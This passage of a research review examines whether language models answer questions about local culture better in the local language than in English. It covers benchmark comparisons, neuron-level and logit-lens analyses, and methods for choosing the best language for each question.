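Stating the country made the models' stories more alike, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated them more stereotypical. Steered stories were more varied than those written with the country stated, and less stereotypical in every language except French.

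### Advice about no particular place

Language can change the cultural setting of an answer even when the question isn't about a place. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice, such as how to sleep better or start investing, and gave them to five small and medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Each model answered every request ten times in each language. The researchers translated the replies into English and had another language model judge which of six cultures each reply reflected. It matched most replies to the culture associated with the original language.

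The judge had instructions to consider tone, formality and idioms, which can survive translation, so it could label a reply Indian even if the advice was the same as in English. One of the supposedly culture-free requests gave the price of a house as 75 lakh (a lakh is an Indian unit for 100,000). Because advice has no single right answer, the experiment can't show whether the models recalled more local facts.

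Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 CulturalBench questions about 29 regions and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy varied between languages by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.00000001). When they instead added different random strings of characters to the questions, accuracy hardly varied (p = 0.80). So the language mattered, but their test doesn't show that Hindi was best for questions about India, because accuracy could also have varied if the model was weak in Swahili or Hebrew.

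### Why a shift in opinions is different

Researchers had already noticed that models' survey answers change with the language of the questions. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes, as if they were 303 Egyptians and 303 matched Americans who had taken it. GPT-3.5's agreement with the Egyptians' real answers rose from 47.1% in English to 50.2% in Arabic. Llama 2, which learned mainly from English text, agreed with them 3.3 percentage points less in Arabic than in English.

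As with other measures of attitudes, a better match isn't evidence of better recall, because the score can rise without the model retrieving any fact about Egypt.

Switching languages also doesn't always shift models' answers in the same direction. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), the prompts stated the user's country whether they were in English or the local language. Switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist but Gemini's more individualist. If the local language simply gave models better access to a country's values, the two models' answers should have shifted in similar directions.

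Naming the country has a more consistent effect than changing the question's language. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that most of the eight models they tested were closest to American values when the prompt named no culture. Seven of the eight moved closer to a country's values when the prompt named that country.

### What remains when the question names the country

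BLEND's questions name the country in both languages, and so do the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used for local questions. On BLEND, GPT-4 still scored 6 to 14 points higher in the local language on questions about Spain, Mexico, China and Indonesia, so a missing country name can't explain those gaps.

The language could still have some influence, because models don't always use what they know about the setting. Miao and colleagues gave models conversations with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop. After one or two hints, the models identified the country almost perfectly, but they often answered in the wrong units or currency. Stating the country outright helped most of them, though not Llama 3.2-11B. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added the country to their questions, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were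 American answers.

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) tested this on BLEND. They removed the country from its multiple-choice questions, asked them in eight languages, and measured how well each model's answers agreed across languages. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemma 2-27B scored 0.58. Telling it to answer as a person from a particular country, such as Mexico, raised the average only to 0.62. Agreement rose even less for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

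The language may still have shifted these models' answers towards a different culture, or the models may just have made different mistakes in each language. Telling a model to answer as a Mexican is also less direct than asking it about Mexico. Still, naming the country may not completely cancel the effect of the language, so the language could account for part of the in-language advantage on BLEND.

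Cultural cues in the question's language are much less likely to explain all of the local-language advantage than part of it. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini a hint about a fact's original language, it regained only part of the performance it had lost. Gaber and colleagues found a language advantage even for invented companies, which belong to no culture.

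## What happens inside the model when the language changes?

A model that answers a question correctly in Korean but not in English must hold the fact in some form, unless it guessed. Romanou and colleagues take such cases as a sign that access to knowledge may depend on the question's language, but test scores can't show where the English attempt goes wrong. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the model's internal calculations. Ying and colleagues did this with two small models to try to explain their own accuracy results. Other researchers have also changed the calculations to see how the answers change.

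### What a neuron does

Each layer of a model updates a token's list of numbers partly through a feed-forward network, which contains thousands of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its own learned weights and adds up the results. An activation function then turns this sum into the neuron's activation, leaving large positive sums roughly unchanged and bringing negative sums close to zero. Each neuron also has a second list of learned weights, which the model multiplies by the activation and adds to the token's numbers.

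The weights describe a pattern, and the model adds the second list when that pattern appears. For example, a neuron might activate strongly on text about Chinese kindergartens and make the answer "three" more likely. Real neurons are rarely this simple, but many researchers think models store much of their factual knowledge this way.

### Ying and colleagues' neuron counts

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons in each. Ying and colleagues recorded the activations for every token of an answer and kept the five highest in each layer. A question therefore has at most 160 "key neurons" out of about 459,000. For a question asked in both Chinese and English, they calculated

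p = |N_zh − N_en| / |N_zh|,

where N_zh and N_en are the sets of key neurons for the Chinese and English answers. The top of the fraction counts the neurons that are in the Chinese set but not in the English one.

Suppose a question about preschools in China has 150 key neurons in Chinese, and 60 of them are also key in English. Then p = 90/150 = 60%. If the matching question about American preschools also has 150 key neurons in Chinese, but 69 of them are also key in English, then p = 81/150 = 54%. (These counts are invented.) Ying and colleagues averaged p separately over the questions about China and those about the United States, then compared the averages. They did the same for the other five languages.

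In Llama-3-8B, the share was higher for local questions than for American ones in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Persian, where the model had an in-language advantage. It was lower in Sundanese, where the model had no advantage. Qwen2.5-7B fitted the same pattern, with a higher share in Chinese and Korean and a lower one in Persian and Sundanese. Spanish was the exception. Ying and colleagues suggest that Spanish and English are so similar that the models use more of the same neurons for both, but they did not test this.

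They conclude that asking in the local language activates knowledge that the model can't fully reach in English. However, the higher share could also be a consequence of the in-language advantage rather than its cause. If Llama answers a question correctly in Chinese and wrongly in English, it is writing two different answers, so different neurons are likely to have the highest activations. Looking only at questions where both answers mean the same thing would help to settle this.

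The same answer uses different tokens in different languages, and some neurons mainly help to produce particular words, so differences in which neurons are active may partly reflect wording. Comparing local questions with American ones only partly removes this effect. A Chinese answer about American sport may contain "NBA", as in English, while an answer about Chinese food probably contains only Chinese characters. For Korean, the persona in the prompt may also have affected which neurons were active.

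### Do more active neurons mean better answers?

Across the six languages, the share of neurons specific to the local language averaged 57% in Llama-3-8B and 67% in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version with better multilingual abilities. Ying and colleagues suggest that developers could track this share during training to gauge how well a model uses its multilingual knowledge.

But a higher share also means less overlap with English, which might make a model worse at transferring knowledge between languages. Qwen2.5-7B had a share of 66%, well above Llama-3-8B's, yet it showed the in-language advantage in fewer languages. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data and design limit comparisons between model families.

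They also counted how many different neurons were key neurons for at least one question in a set. For Llama-3-8B's English questions, this count had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy. That correlation is based on at most seven data points, because the English questions cover only seven places. It also compares places within one language, so it doesn't directly show what happens when the language changes. Repetitive answers could produce the same correlation. A model that knows little about West Java may repeatedly name the same few dishes, which would activate fewer different neurons and also lower its accuracy.

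Ying and colleagues switched off key neurons in one test, but only to choose how many to keep per layer. They looked for a number at which Llama's score on American questions in English fell sharply while its score on ARC, a set of science questions, barely changed. They did not switch off the neurons specific to Chinese and check whether the advantage on questions about China disappeared.

### Separating language neurons from culture neurons

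Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, switched off neurons to see what they do. They first measured how often each neuron was active in Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. If p_k is language k's share of a neuron's activity, the neuron's entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

A neuron that is equally active in all six languages has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79. One with 90% of its activity in Persian and 2% in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.49. Namazifard and Galke labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons. They found culture neurons in the same way, using proverbs, survey statements, stories and other texts from six cultures. On average, 57% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons, and they call these pure culture neurons.

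Switching off one culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on their predictions for other cultures. In Llama 3.1-8B, the pure culture neurons accounted for about 76% of the damage. However, this test measured text prediction and did not directly measure how well the models answer questions. The cultural texts also include sentences in the local language, such as a German statement that family is important, so some of the neurons counted as culture neurons may be language neurons.

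Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, could not reproduce the experiment's result with Gemma 3-12B. They found only 60 pure culture neurons for Danish and 80 for German. Switching off the pure neurons had little effect on the model's predictions and did not noticeably change its accuracy on cultural questions in English. They suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are language neurons. Their version of Gemma had been trained to follow instructions and the one in the original experiment had not, which may explain part of the difference in results.

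### Switching off neurons on BLEND

Yamamoto and colleagues used another method to find neurons that matter for BLEND's multiple-choice questions, which are in English. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with that activation. This estimates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were switched off, without testing millions of neurons one at a time. To exclude neurons that only help with multiple-choice tests, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options with no question. They also removed neurons that mainly respond to country names.

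The researchers chose the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, then tested the models on education, family and holidays. They also gave the models BLEND's short-answer questions on the same three topics, each in the local language. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after they switched off the chosen neurons, which were less than 1% of the total.

| Model | Multiple choice in English, before | After | Short answers in the local language, before | After |
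|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 51.1 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 47.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 43.9 | 20.6 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 23.4 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered scores by at most 2.4 points on the multiple-choice questions and 4.5 on the short answers. With the neurons linked to cultural knowledge switched off, most models still did nearly as well on tests of general language understanding. But Llama's score on common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 52.0%, so in that model these neurons handle much more than cultural knowledge.

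Neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues identified using only English questions also matter when the question is in another language. The models therefore seem to use some of the same machinery for cultural questions in any language. Switching these neurons off causes a larger drop in the English columns, but the question formats differ, so this doesn't mean that the models rely on the machinery more in English. Testing whether these neurons affect the in-language advantage would require asking the short-answer questions in English too, with the same neurons switched off.

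Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to particular countries. In all six models, switching off China's neurons hurt performance on questions about China more than on questions about any of the other 15 places. On average, switching off South Korea's neurons hurt performance more on questions about China than on questions about North Korea, which shares South Korea's language. All these questions were in English, and the result suggests that the neurons relate more to information about each place than to its language.

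The two studies also disagree about where culture neurons are. Namazifard and Galke found them mostly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the lower and middle ones. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers 25 cultural groups and models that also process images, supports the second finding. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that neurons in the upper layers may mostly respond to words typical of a culture.

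### Does the model think in English?

If models share machinery between languages, they might translate everything into English first. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for signs of this in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A model normally converts a token's numbers into a prediction only after the last layer. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies this step at earlier layers too, to show which word the numbers are closest to at each one.

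When a Llama 2 model was asked to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its early layers gave nothing recognisable, its middle layers gave "flower", and only its last layers gave the Chinese word, 花. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70.

Wendler and colleagues think that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English. They do not conclude that the model translates into English. Most of the information in those layers has no direct bearing on the next word, so the logit lens misses it. The tasks were also very simple, such as translating or repeating single words.

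Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this idea with activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the numbers at one layer from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes. In one case, the first prompt asked Llama 2 to translate "book" from German into Italian and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. The result depended on the layer at which they copied the numbers:

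| Layer | What the second prompt produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The output language could therefore change while the concept stayed the same. In another test, Dumas and colleagues averaged the numbers for a concept across several languages and inserted the average into the model. The model then translated the concept better than before, which would be surprising if each language had its own incompatible version of the concept. They found similar results in six other models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5.

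Later models still lean towards English, but by different amounts. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compared four of them and found the strongest leaning in Gemma 2 and the weakest in Aya 23, which Cohere designed for many languages. In these models, grammatical function words did not pass through an English-like stage. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than Swallow, a model adapted to Japanese. That study also used the logit lens, but cautions that the method is suggestive and doesn't establish causes.

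### Where recall fails

Recalling a fact can be harder for a language model than translating the answer. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts, such as Thailand's main religion, in each of six languages. Outside English, the model got 21.3% right. In about a fifth of the failures, the logit lens showed the right answer in English in the middle layers, but the model didn't produce it in the language of the question. In the rest, the right English answer was never the top prediction.

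The model could often translate these answers when asked only to translate them. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers when translating and when recalling a fact, and added this difference at layer 21. In cases where the right English answer had appeared, this raised the rate at which the model expressed it correctly from 40% to 68%. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) also found failures at this late stage and reduced them with a shortcut that skips the final layers.

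For the other failures, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers over prompts that began with five solved examples, then added this average at layer 3. They used the same addition for many different questions, as Veselovsky and colleagues did in their steering experiments. Together, the two additions raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

An average over ten kinds of fact can't contain the currency of one country. Much of the gain must therefore come from facts already in the model that the original question didn't bring out. Some of it could come from better guessing, since questions about religions or types of animal have few likely answers. Putting the five solved examples directly in the prompt worked even better.

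These experiments explain why a model might do worse outside English, the opposite of the in-language advantage. If all recall went through an English-centred process, as Lu and colleagues propose, a model should never do worse in English, except because of translation errors. Their account therefore can't be complete for local facts. They did test some local facts, such as which instrument the Japanese composer Joe Hisaishi plays, but their averages combine these with facts that are local to none of the languages tested.

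### How concepts can be shared when recall is not

A model can represent a person in the same way in two languages and still recall a fact about them in only one. Take Tobias Meister, the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German. Suppose that the model's numbers contain a component for Meister, equal to 1 in both languages, and a component for German, equal to 1 in German and 0 in English. A neuron that adds "Brad Pitt" has weights of 0.7 and 0.6 for these components, and is active only when the total exceeds 1:

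- In German: 0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.3, so the neuron is active.
- In English: 0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.7, so it is not.

The model recognises Meister equally well in both languages, but it retrieves the fact only when the question is in German. If the neuron's weight for Meister were 1.2, it would work in English too. But if the training text mentioned his dubbing only in German, the German component was always present, so training did not particularly favour weights that would let the neuron work without it. This example is simplified and its numbers are invented, and real models spread facts over many neurons.

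Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English. The models developed matching internal structures for the two copies but transferred no measurable knowledge between them, so shared concepts are not enough for knowledge to transfer.

A model may also fail to connect two versions of a name written in different scripts. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that the main barrier to recall was often a change of script rather than language, and traced part of the problem to difficulty matching names across scripts. A small amount of further training in how to reason reduced the problem, so the models had already stored some of the facts they had failed to recall.

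The language a model reasons in may also matter. *x1* (2026) describes models trained to adapt their reasoning language to the question. These models generated fewer cultural facts than the models they were built from, but more of those facts were correct. The extra training may have improved their recall in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

### Is the fact missing or just out of reach?

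Patching, which copies a model's internal numbers from one prompt into another, could show whether a model that fails in English lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) patched numbers from a mythology question about one culture into a question about another, then checked whether the model now preferred the first culture's name for a mythological figure. At the best layer, it did in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. But that layer was usually about nine-tenths of the way through the model, where the numbers may already contain the answer. Copying them could transfer the name itself and reveal little about how the model found it.

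A test of the in-language advantage should therefore copy the numbers at an earlier layer, where the answer is not yet present. Gaber and colleagues' models would be a good place to start, because the researchers know how often each invented fact appeared in each language. They could take a question that a model answers correctly in Arabic but not in English, such as what the invented company Cultramive sells, and copy the numbers for the company's name from the Arabic question into the English one.

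If the model then answers correctly in English, its later layers were already able to supply the fact, but the English question did not trigger it. If it still fails, the fact might be missing from the part of the model used for English, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong layer. Copying the numbers between two Arabic wordings of the question would help rule out that mistake. The model should still give wrong answers about facts that never appeared in its training data, whatever the researchers copy.

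They could also add only the average difference between Arabic and English numbers, which contains nothing about Cultramive. If that were enough to produce the right answer, the model could reach the fact from the English question but would need a signal that the question is in Arabic, as in the Meister example. If only the numbers for the name worked, the more likely problem would be that the model doesn't connect the English spelling with the company it read about in Arabic.

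The same test would work on real local questions with an open-weight model that does better in the local language, such as Gemma 4-31B. Researchers would be less certain what the model was trained on, but they could start with the INCLUDE-2.0 questions it answered correctly only in the local language.

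## Can a system use the better language for each question?

Even a model that clearly does better in the local language gets some local questions right only in English, as GPT-5.5 did in the tests by Romanou and colleagues. A system that always picked the better language for each question would get those right too.

### How much a perfect choice could gain

Suppose a model answers 100 local questions in both languages, with these invented results:

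| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 55 |
| Right only in the local language | 12 |
| Right only in English | 8 |
| Wrong in both | 25 |

Always using the local language gives 67 right answers, and always using English gives 63. A perfect choice gives 75.

The choice of language matters only for the 20 questions that the model gets right in one language but not the other. Always using the local language already gets 12 of those right, so a system has to pick the correct language for more than 60% of them to be worth using. If it picks correctly for 15 of the 20, the score rises from 67 to 70, which is less than half the possible gain.

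Stronger models have less to gain from choosing the language for each question. For GPT-5.5, the local language is the right choice on about 73% of the questions where the choice matters, and a system that always chose correctly would add only 4.4 points. For Llama 3.1-8B, such a system would add 13 points to the English score, but much of that gain is luck that no system could predict. A model that guessed among four options in both languages would get at least one of its two guesses right 44% of the time.

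### Choosing a language by topic

In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) tried to learn which language suits each topic. They had models reason through and answer thousands of multiple-choice questions in 16 languages, using one language at a time. Software grouped the questions into topics by meaning, and the researchers recorded the most accurate language for each topic. For a new question, the system finds the closest topic and answers once, in the language recorded for that topic.

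Most of the computation comes at the start, when each model has to write 128,000 answers (8,000 training questions in each of 16 languages). After that, each question needs only a translation and one reply.

The nine models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. On CultureAtlas, a set of claims about different countries, the method was 10.4% more accurate than the best alternative. This is a relative gain, like going from 50% to 55%. On BLEND, it did 23.6% better than using English, but only about as well as using the best single language for every question.

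Even the gain over English is doubtful. Gemma 3-12B scored 24% on BLEND in English, slightly below chance, but Yamamoto and colleagues measured 64.2% for the same model on BLEND's English multiple-choice questions. Many of its English replies may have failed because of their format. If so, another language would look better even if it gave the model no more knowledge.

The chosen languages were also odd. For a group of questions entirely about China, the best language was Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese, depending on the model. Several languages often tied for first place, so some of these choices may be due to chance.

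Agarwal and colleagues also tried using the main language of the country in the question, but their 16 languages didn't include many of those main languages. They assigned English to seven of BLEND's 14 places outside the United States and the United Kingdom, and Arabic to another, Ethiopia. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether choosing the language by topic is better than using the local language.

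### Letting the model choose

When Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to pick a language, the models often picked English. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues had more success with larger models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026). They told the model to work out where a fact probably came from, translate the question into a suitable language, answer it, and translate the answer back.

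The table shows results on ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues' test of facts covered by only one language's Wikipedia. The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one try was right, which is the highest score possible from choosing among the answers.

| Method | Tries | Accuracy (%) | At least one try right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly in the question's language | 1 | 38.4 | |
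| Reason in the question's language | 1 | 44.6 | |
| Go through English | 1 | 47.6 | |
| Go through the fact's original language | 1 | 51.0 | |
| Work out which language to use | 1 | 53.1 | |
| Reason in the question's language repeatedly | 13 | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| Try each of a fixed set of languages | 12 or 13 | 54.0 | 79.3 |
| Work out which language to use, repeatedly | 13 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

A system that chose which language to reason in for each question scored 8.5 points higher than one that reasoned in the question's language, at about the same cost. Choosing the language also raised accuracy on English questions from 49.2% to 56.2%.

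For example, Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. When the model went through English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it identified the name as Hispanic, switched to Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

Some of the gain may come from spelling. When the model translated a Japanese question about a district called Preconsa into English, it changed the name to "Prikon" and found no answer. Its Spanish translation restored the original name. The method also improved accuracy on facts that have Wikipedia articles in every language tested, so its benefits aren't limited to local knowledge.

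Most of the potential gain in the last column comes from trying each question repeatedly. Thirteen tries in one language produced at least one right answer for 71.6% of questions, and using different languages raised this to only 79.3%. The system still has to select the right answer, which it did for 54.0% of questions.

A majority vote can easily fail on local facts. If only the Spanish and Portuguese attempts give La Plata and most of the others give Buenos Aires, the vote picks the wrong answer. Diskind and colleagues therefore tried a rule that can favour a less common answer. It scored 54.0%, compared with 53.4% for a majority vote, a difference too small to mean much.

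### Training on the more consistent language

Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, compared languages during training so that the finished model would need only one reply per question. Llama 3.1-8B answered each training question several times in English and several times in the local language. The researchers then measured how much the N answers in each language agreed:

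C = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over every pair of answers,

where e_i is a list of numbers representing the meaning of answer i, and the cosine is higher when two meanings are closer. If three English answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, C is 0.6. If three Spanish answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, C is 0.8, so Spanish counts as the stronger language. The researchers translated its most typical answer into English and trained the model to give that answer there.

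The model's average English score on BLEND rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, while its average in the local languages barely changed. When the researchers chose the training answer at random, the English score reached 55.9%. Choosing by consistency therefore accounts for about three of the five points gained in English.

Scores on questions about the US and the UK also rose, by two to three points, although English is the local language there. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in a more suitable style.

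The training also lowered scores by 4.4 points in Chinese and by about three points each in Sundanese, Hausa and Assamese. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the drops in the three low-resource languages to very limited training data, but they don't explain the drop in Chinese. For Spain, scores rose by about nine points in both languages, so the in-language advantage remained at around ten points.

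A model can also be consistently wrong. If it answered every Sundanese food question with "seblak", as GPT-4 tended to do, its answers would agree almost perfectly, and this method would teach it to make the same mistake in English.

### Choosing the language of reasoning

A system can also leave the question unchanged and change only the language the model reasons in. Kang and Kim did this with an instruction. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead wrote the first word or phrase of the reasoning, such as "Okay" for English, and let the model continue.

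On mathematics problems, four open-weight models did better when they reasoned in English than in the question's language. The average difference was 1.9 points for Chinese, 8.3 for Korean, 18.5 for Japanese and 31.5 for Swahili.

Reasoning in a country's main language did raise scores on CulturalBench's questions about local culture, but only by 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. The gain in Oceania may have little to do with using another language, since English is the main language of Australia and New Zealand. The evidence that local-language reasoning hurts performance in mathematics is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps with cultural questions.

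*x1* offers better evidence of a cultural benefit. It had a model reason about each training question in English and in another language, then trained the model on whichever version led to the better answer. Accuracy on CulturalBench, whose questions are in English, rose by 1.9 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 3.3 points for one with 14 billion and 0.7 points for one with 32 billion.

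The researchers argue that larger models still benefit from reasoning in a culture's language, because switching to it consistently gained more correct answers than it lost. But the overall gain at 32 billion parameters was less than a point. The training may also have taught the models about culture directly, because a judge chose the better answers by comparing them with known cultural facts.

In other work from 2026, models that reasoned in the local language scored lower. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, a model trained to reason in Japanese scored 86.7% on questions about everyday morality in Japan, compared with 88.3% for the model it was built from. It also did worse on moral questions from English-speaking countries, so its training, mostly in mathematics and coding, may have lowered both scores. *MET* (2026) reports that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language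 lowered its scores on culture-related moral questions by an average of 2.2 points. Neither result shows how well the models recall local facts.

For general use, English still seems to be the better language for reasoning. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared models rewarded during training for reasoning in English with models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language. English generally gave better results, by a margin that varied with the model and language.

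### What teams tried in a competition

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that extended BLEND to 33 pairs of languages and places. The 62 teams that submitted final entries could answer short-answer questions in the local language and in English, and multiple-choice questions in English. Software scored the short answers by matching them to a list, as in BLEND.

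The top-ranked short-answer team, king001, retrieved documents about each region and gave them to GPT-5.2. The team averaged 59.5% on the newly added places, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no documents. The second-ranked team, K-NLPers, used a debate between a general model and models chosen for the continent and country, and scored 55.1%. LocuPrompt, in fourth place, answered in English and translated the answers back.

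The organisers focused on the new places because some models may have trained on the original BLEND, which has been public since 2024. Two teams got perfect scores on its questions about China.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the 13 new places where teams answered in both English and another local language:

| Place (language) | GPT-4.1, local language | GPT-4.1, English | LocuPrompt, translated from English |
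|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | 61.4 | 54.4 | 40.0 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| Taiwan (Mandarin) | 63.4 | 57.4 | 29.2 |
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 60.2 | 57.0 | 34.6 |
| Philippines (Tagalog) | 64.4 | 61.2 | 56.4 |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 61.6 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
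| Ecuador (Spanish) | 53.2 | 61.2 | 54.6 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6 | 47.4 | 26.4 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 | 13.4 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 |

GPT-4.1 did better in the local language for eight places and in English for five. It averaged 56.2% in the local languages and 56.5% in English, but using the better language for each place would have given 60.5%. A system could seek this four-point gain by testing both languages for each place, without choosing a language for each question. The estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the same scores to pick the language and to measure the gain.

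The better language can also depend on the model. On questions about Ecuador, GPT-4.1 did 8 points better in English, but king001's system did 11 points better in Spanish.

In Basque and Irish, translating answers from English worked better than asking GPT-4.1 directly, but in most other languages it worked much worse. LocuPrompt chose a different model for each place, so translation isn't the only difference. Its low scores may also partly reflect strict scoring, since a translated answer can be correct but use different words from the local list. One team's human judges rated its Persian answers 18 points higher than the scoring software did.

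GUIR, the winning team on multiple-choice questions, used repeated reasoning, majority votes and a debate between copies of a model. It averaged 94.8%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1. Those questions were all in English, so the result can't show whether combining languages helps.

### Which language to use

The local language is a good first choice when a strong commercial model handles it well, as with French, Japanese or Korean, and the answer appears mainly in local sources. English is usually safer when the model is small, when the language is one like Irish or Amharic, or when the fact is published mainly in English, even if someone then has to translate the answer. A small model with extra training in the local language can be an exception.

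Zhang and colleagues' results also favour English for mathematics and science. But someone with a well-written question in French may lose more by translating it badly than they gain from the model's better English.

People who have to ask in English can name the country and tell the model to work out which language the answer is most likely to appear in. Those who read both languages can ask in each, in separate conversations. If the answers differ, at least one needs checking, though matching answers may also be wrong. When the answer is likely to be online, web search may matter more than the choice of language, since searching removed the average difference between the original languages and English in *MSQA*.

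Developers can start by testing their own model on a few hundred questions for each place, separating local questions from culture-neutral ones. A fixed rule for choosing the language based on the results takes almost no extra computation, but it may not help much. For the largest Basque-trained model that Etxaniz and colleagues tested, using Basque for local questions and English for the rest would have added only about one point over using English throughout. A more complicated system should have to beat both this kind of rule and the same model given an equal number of tries in one language.
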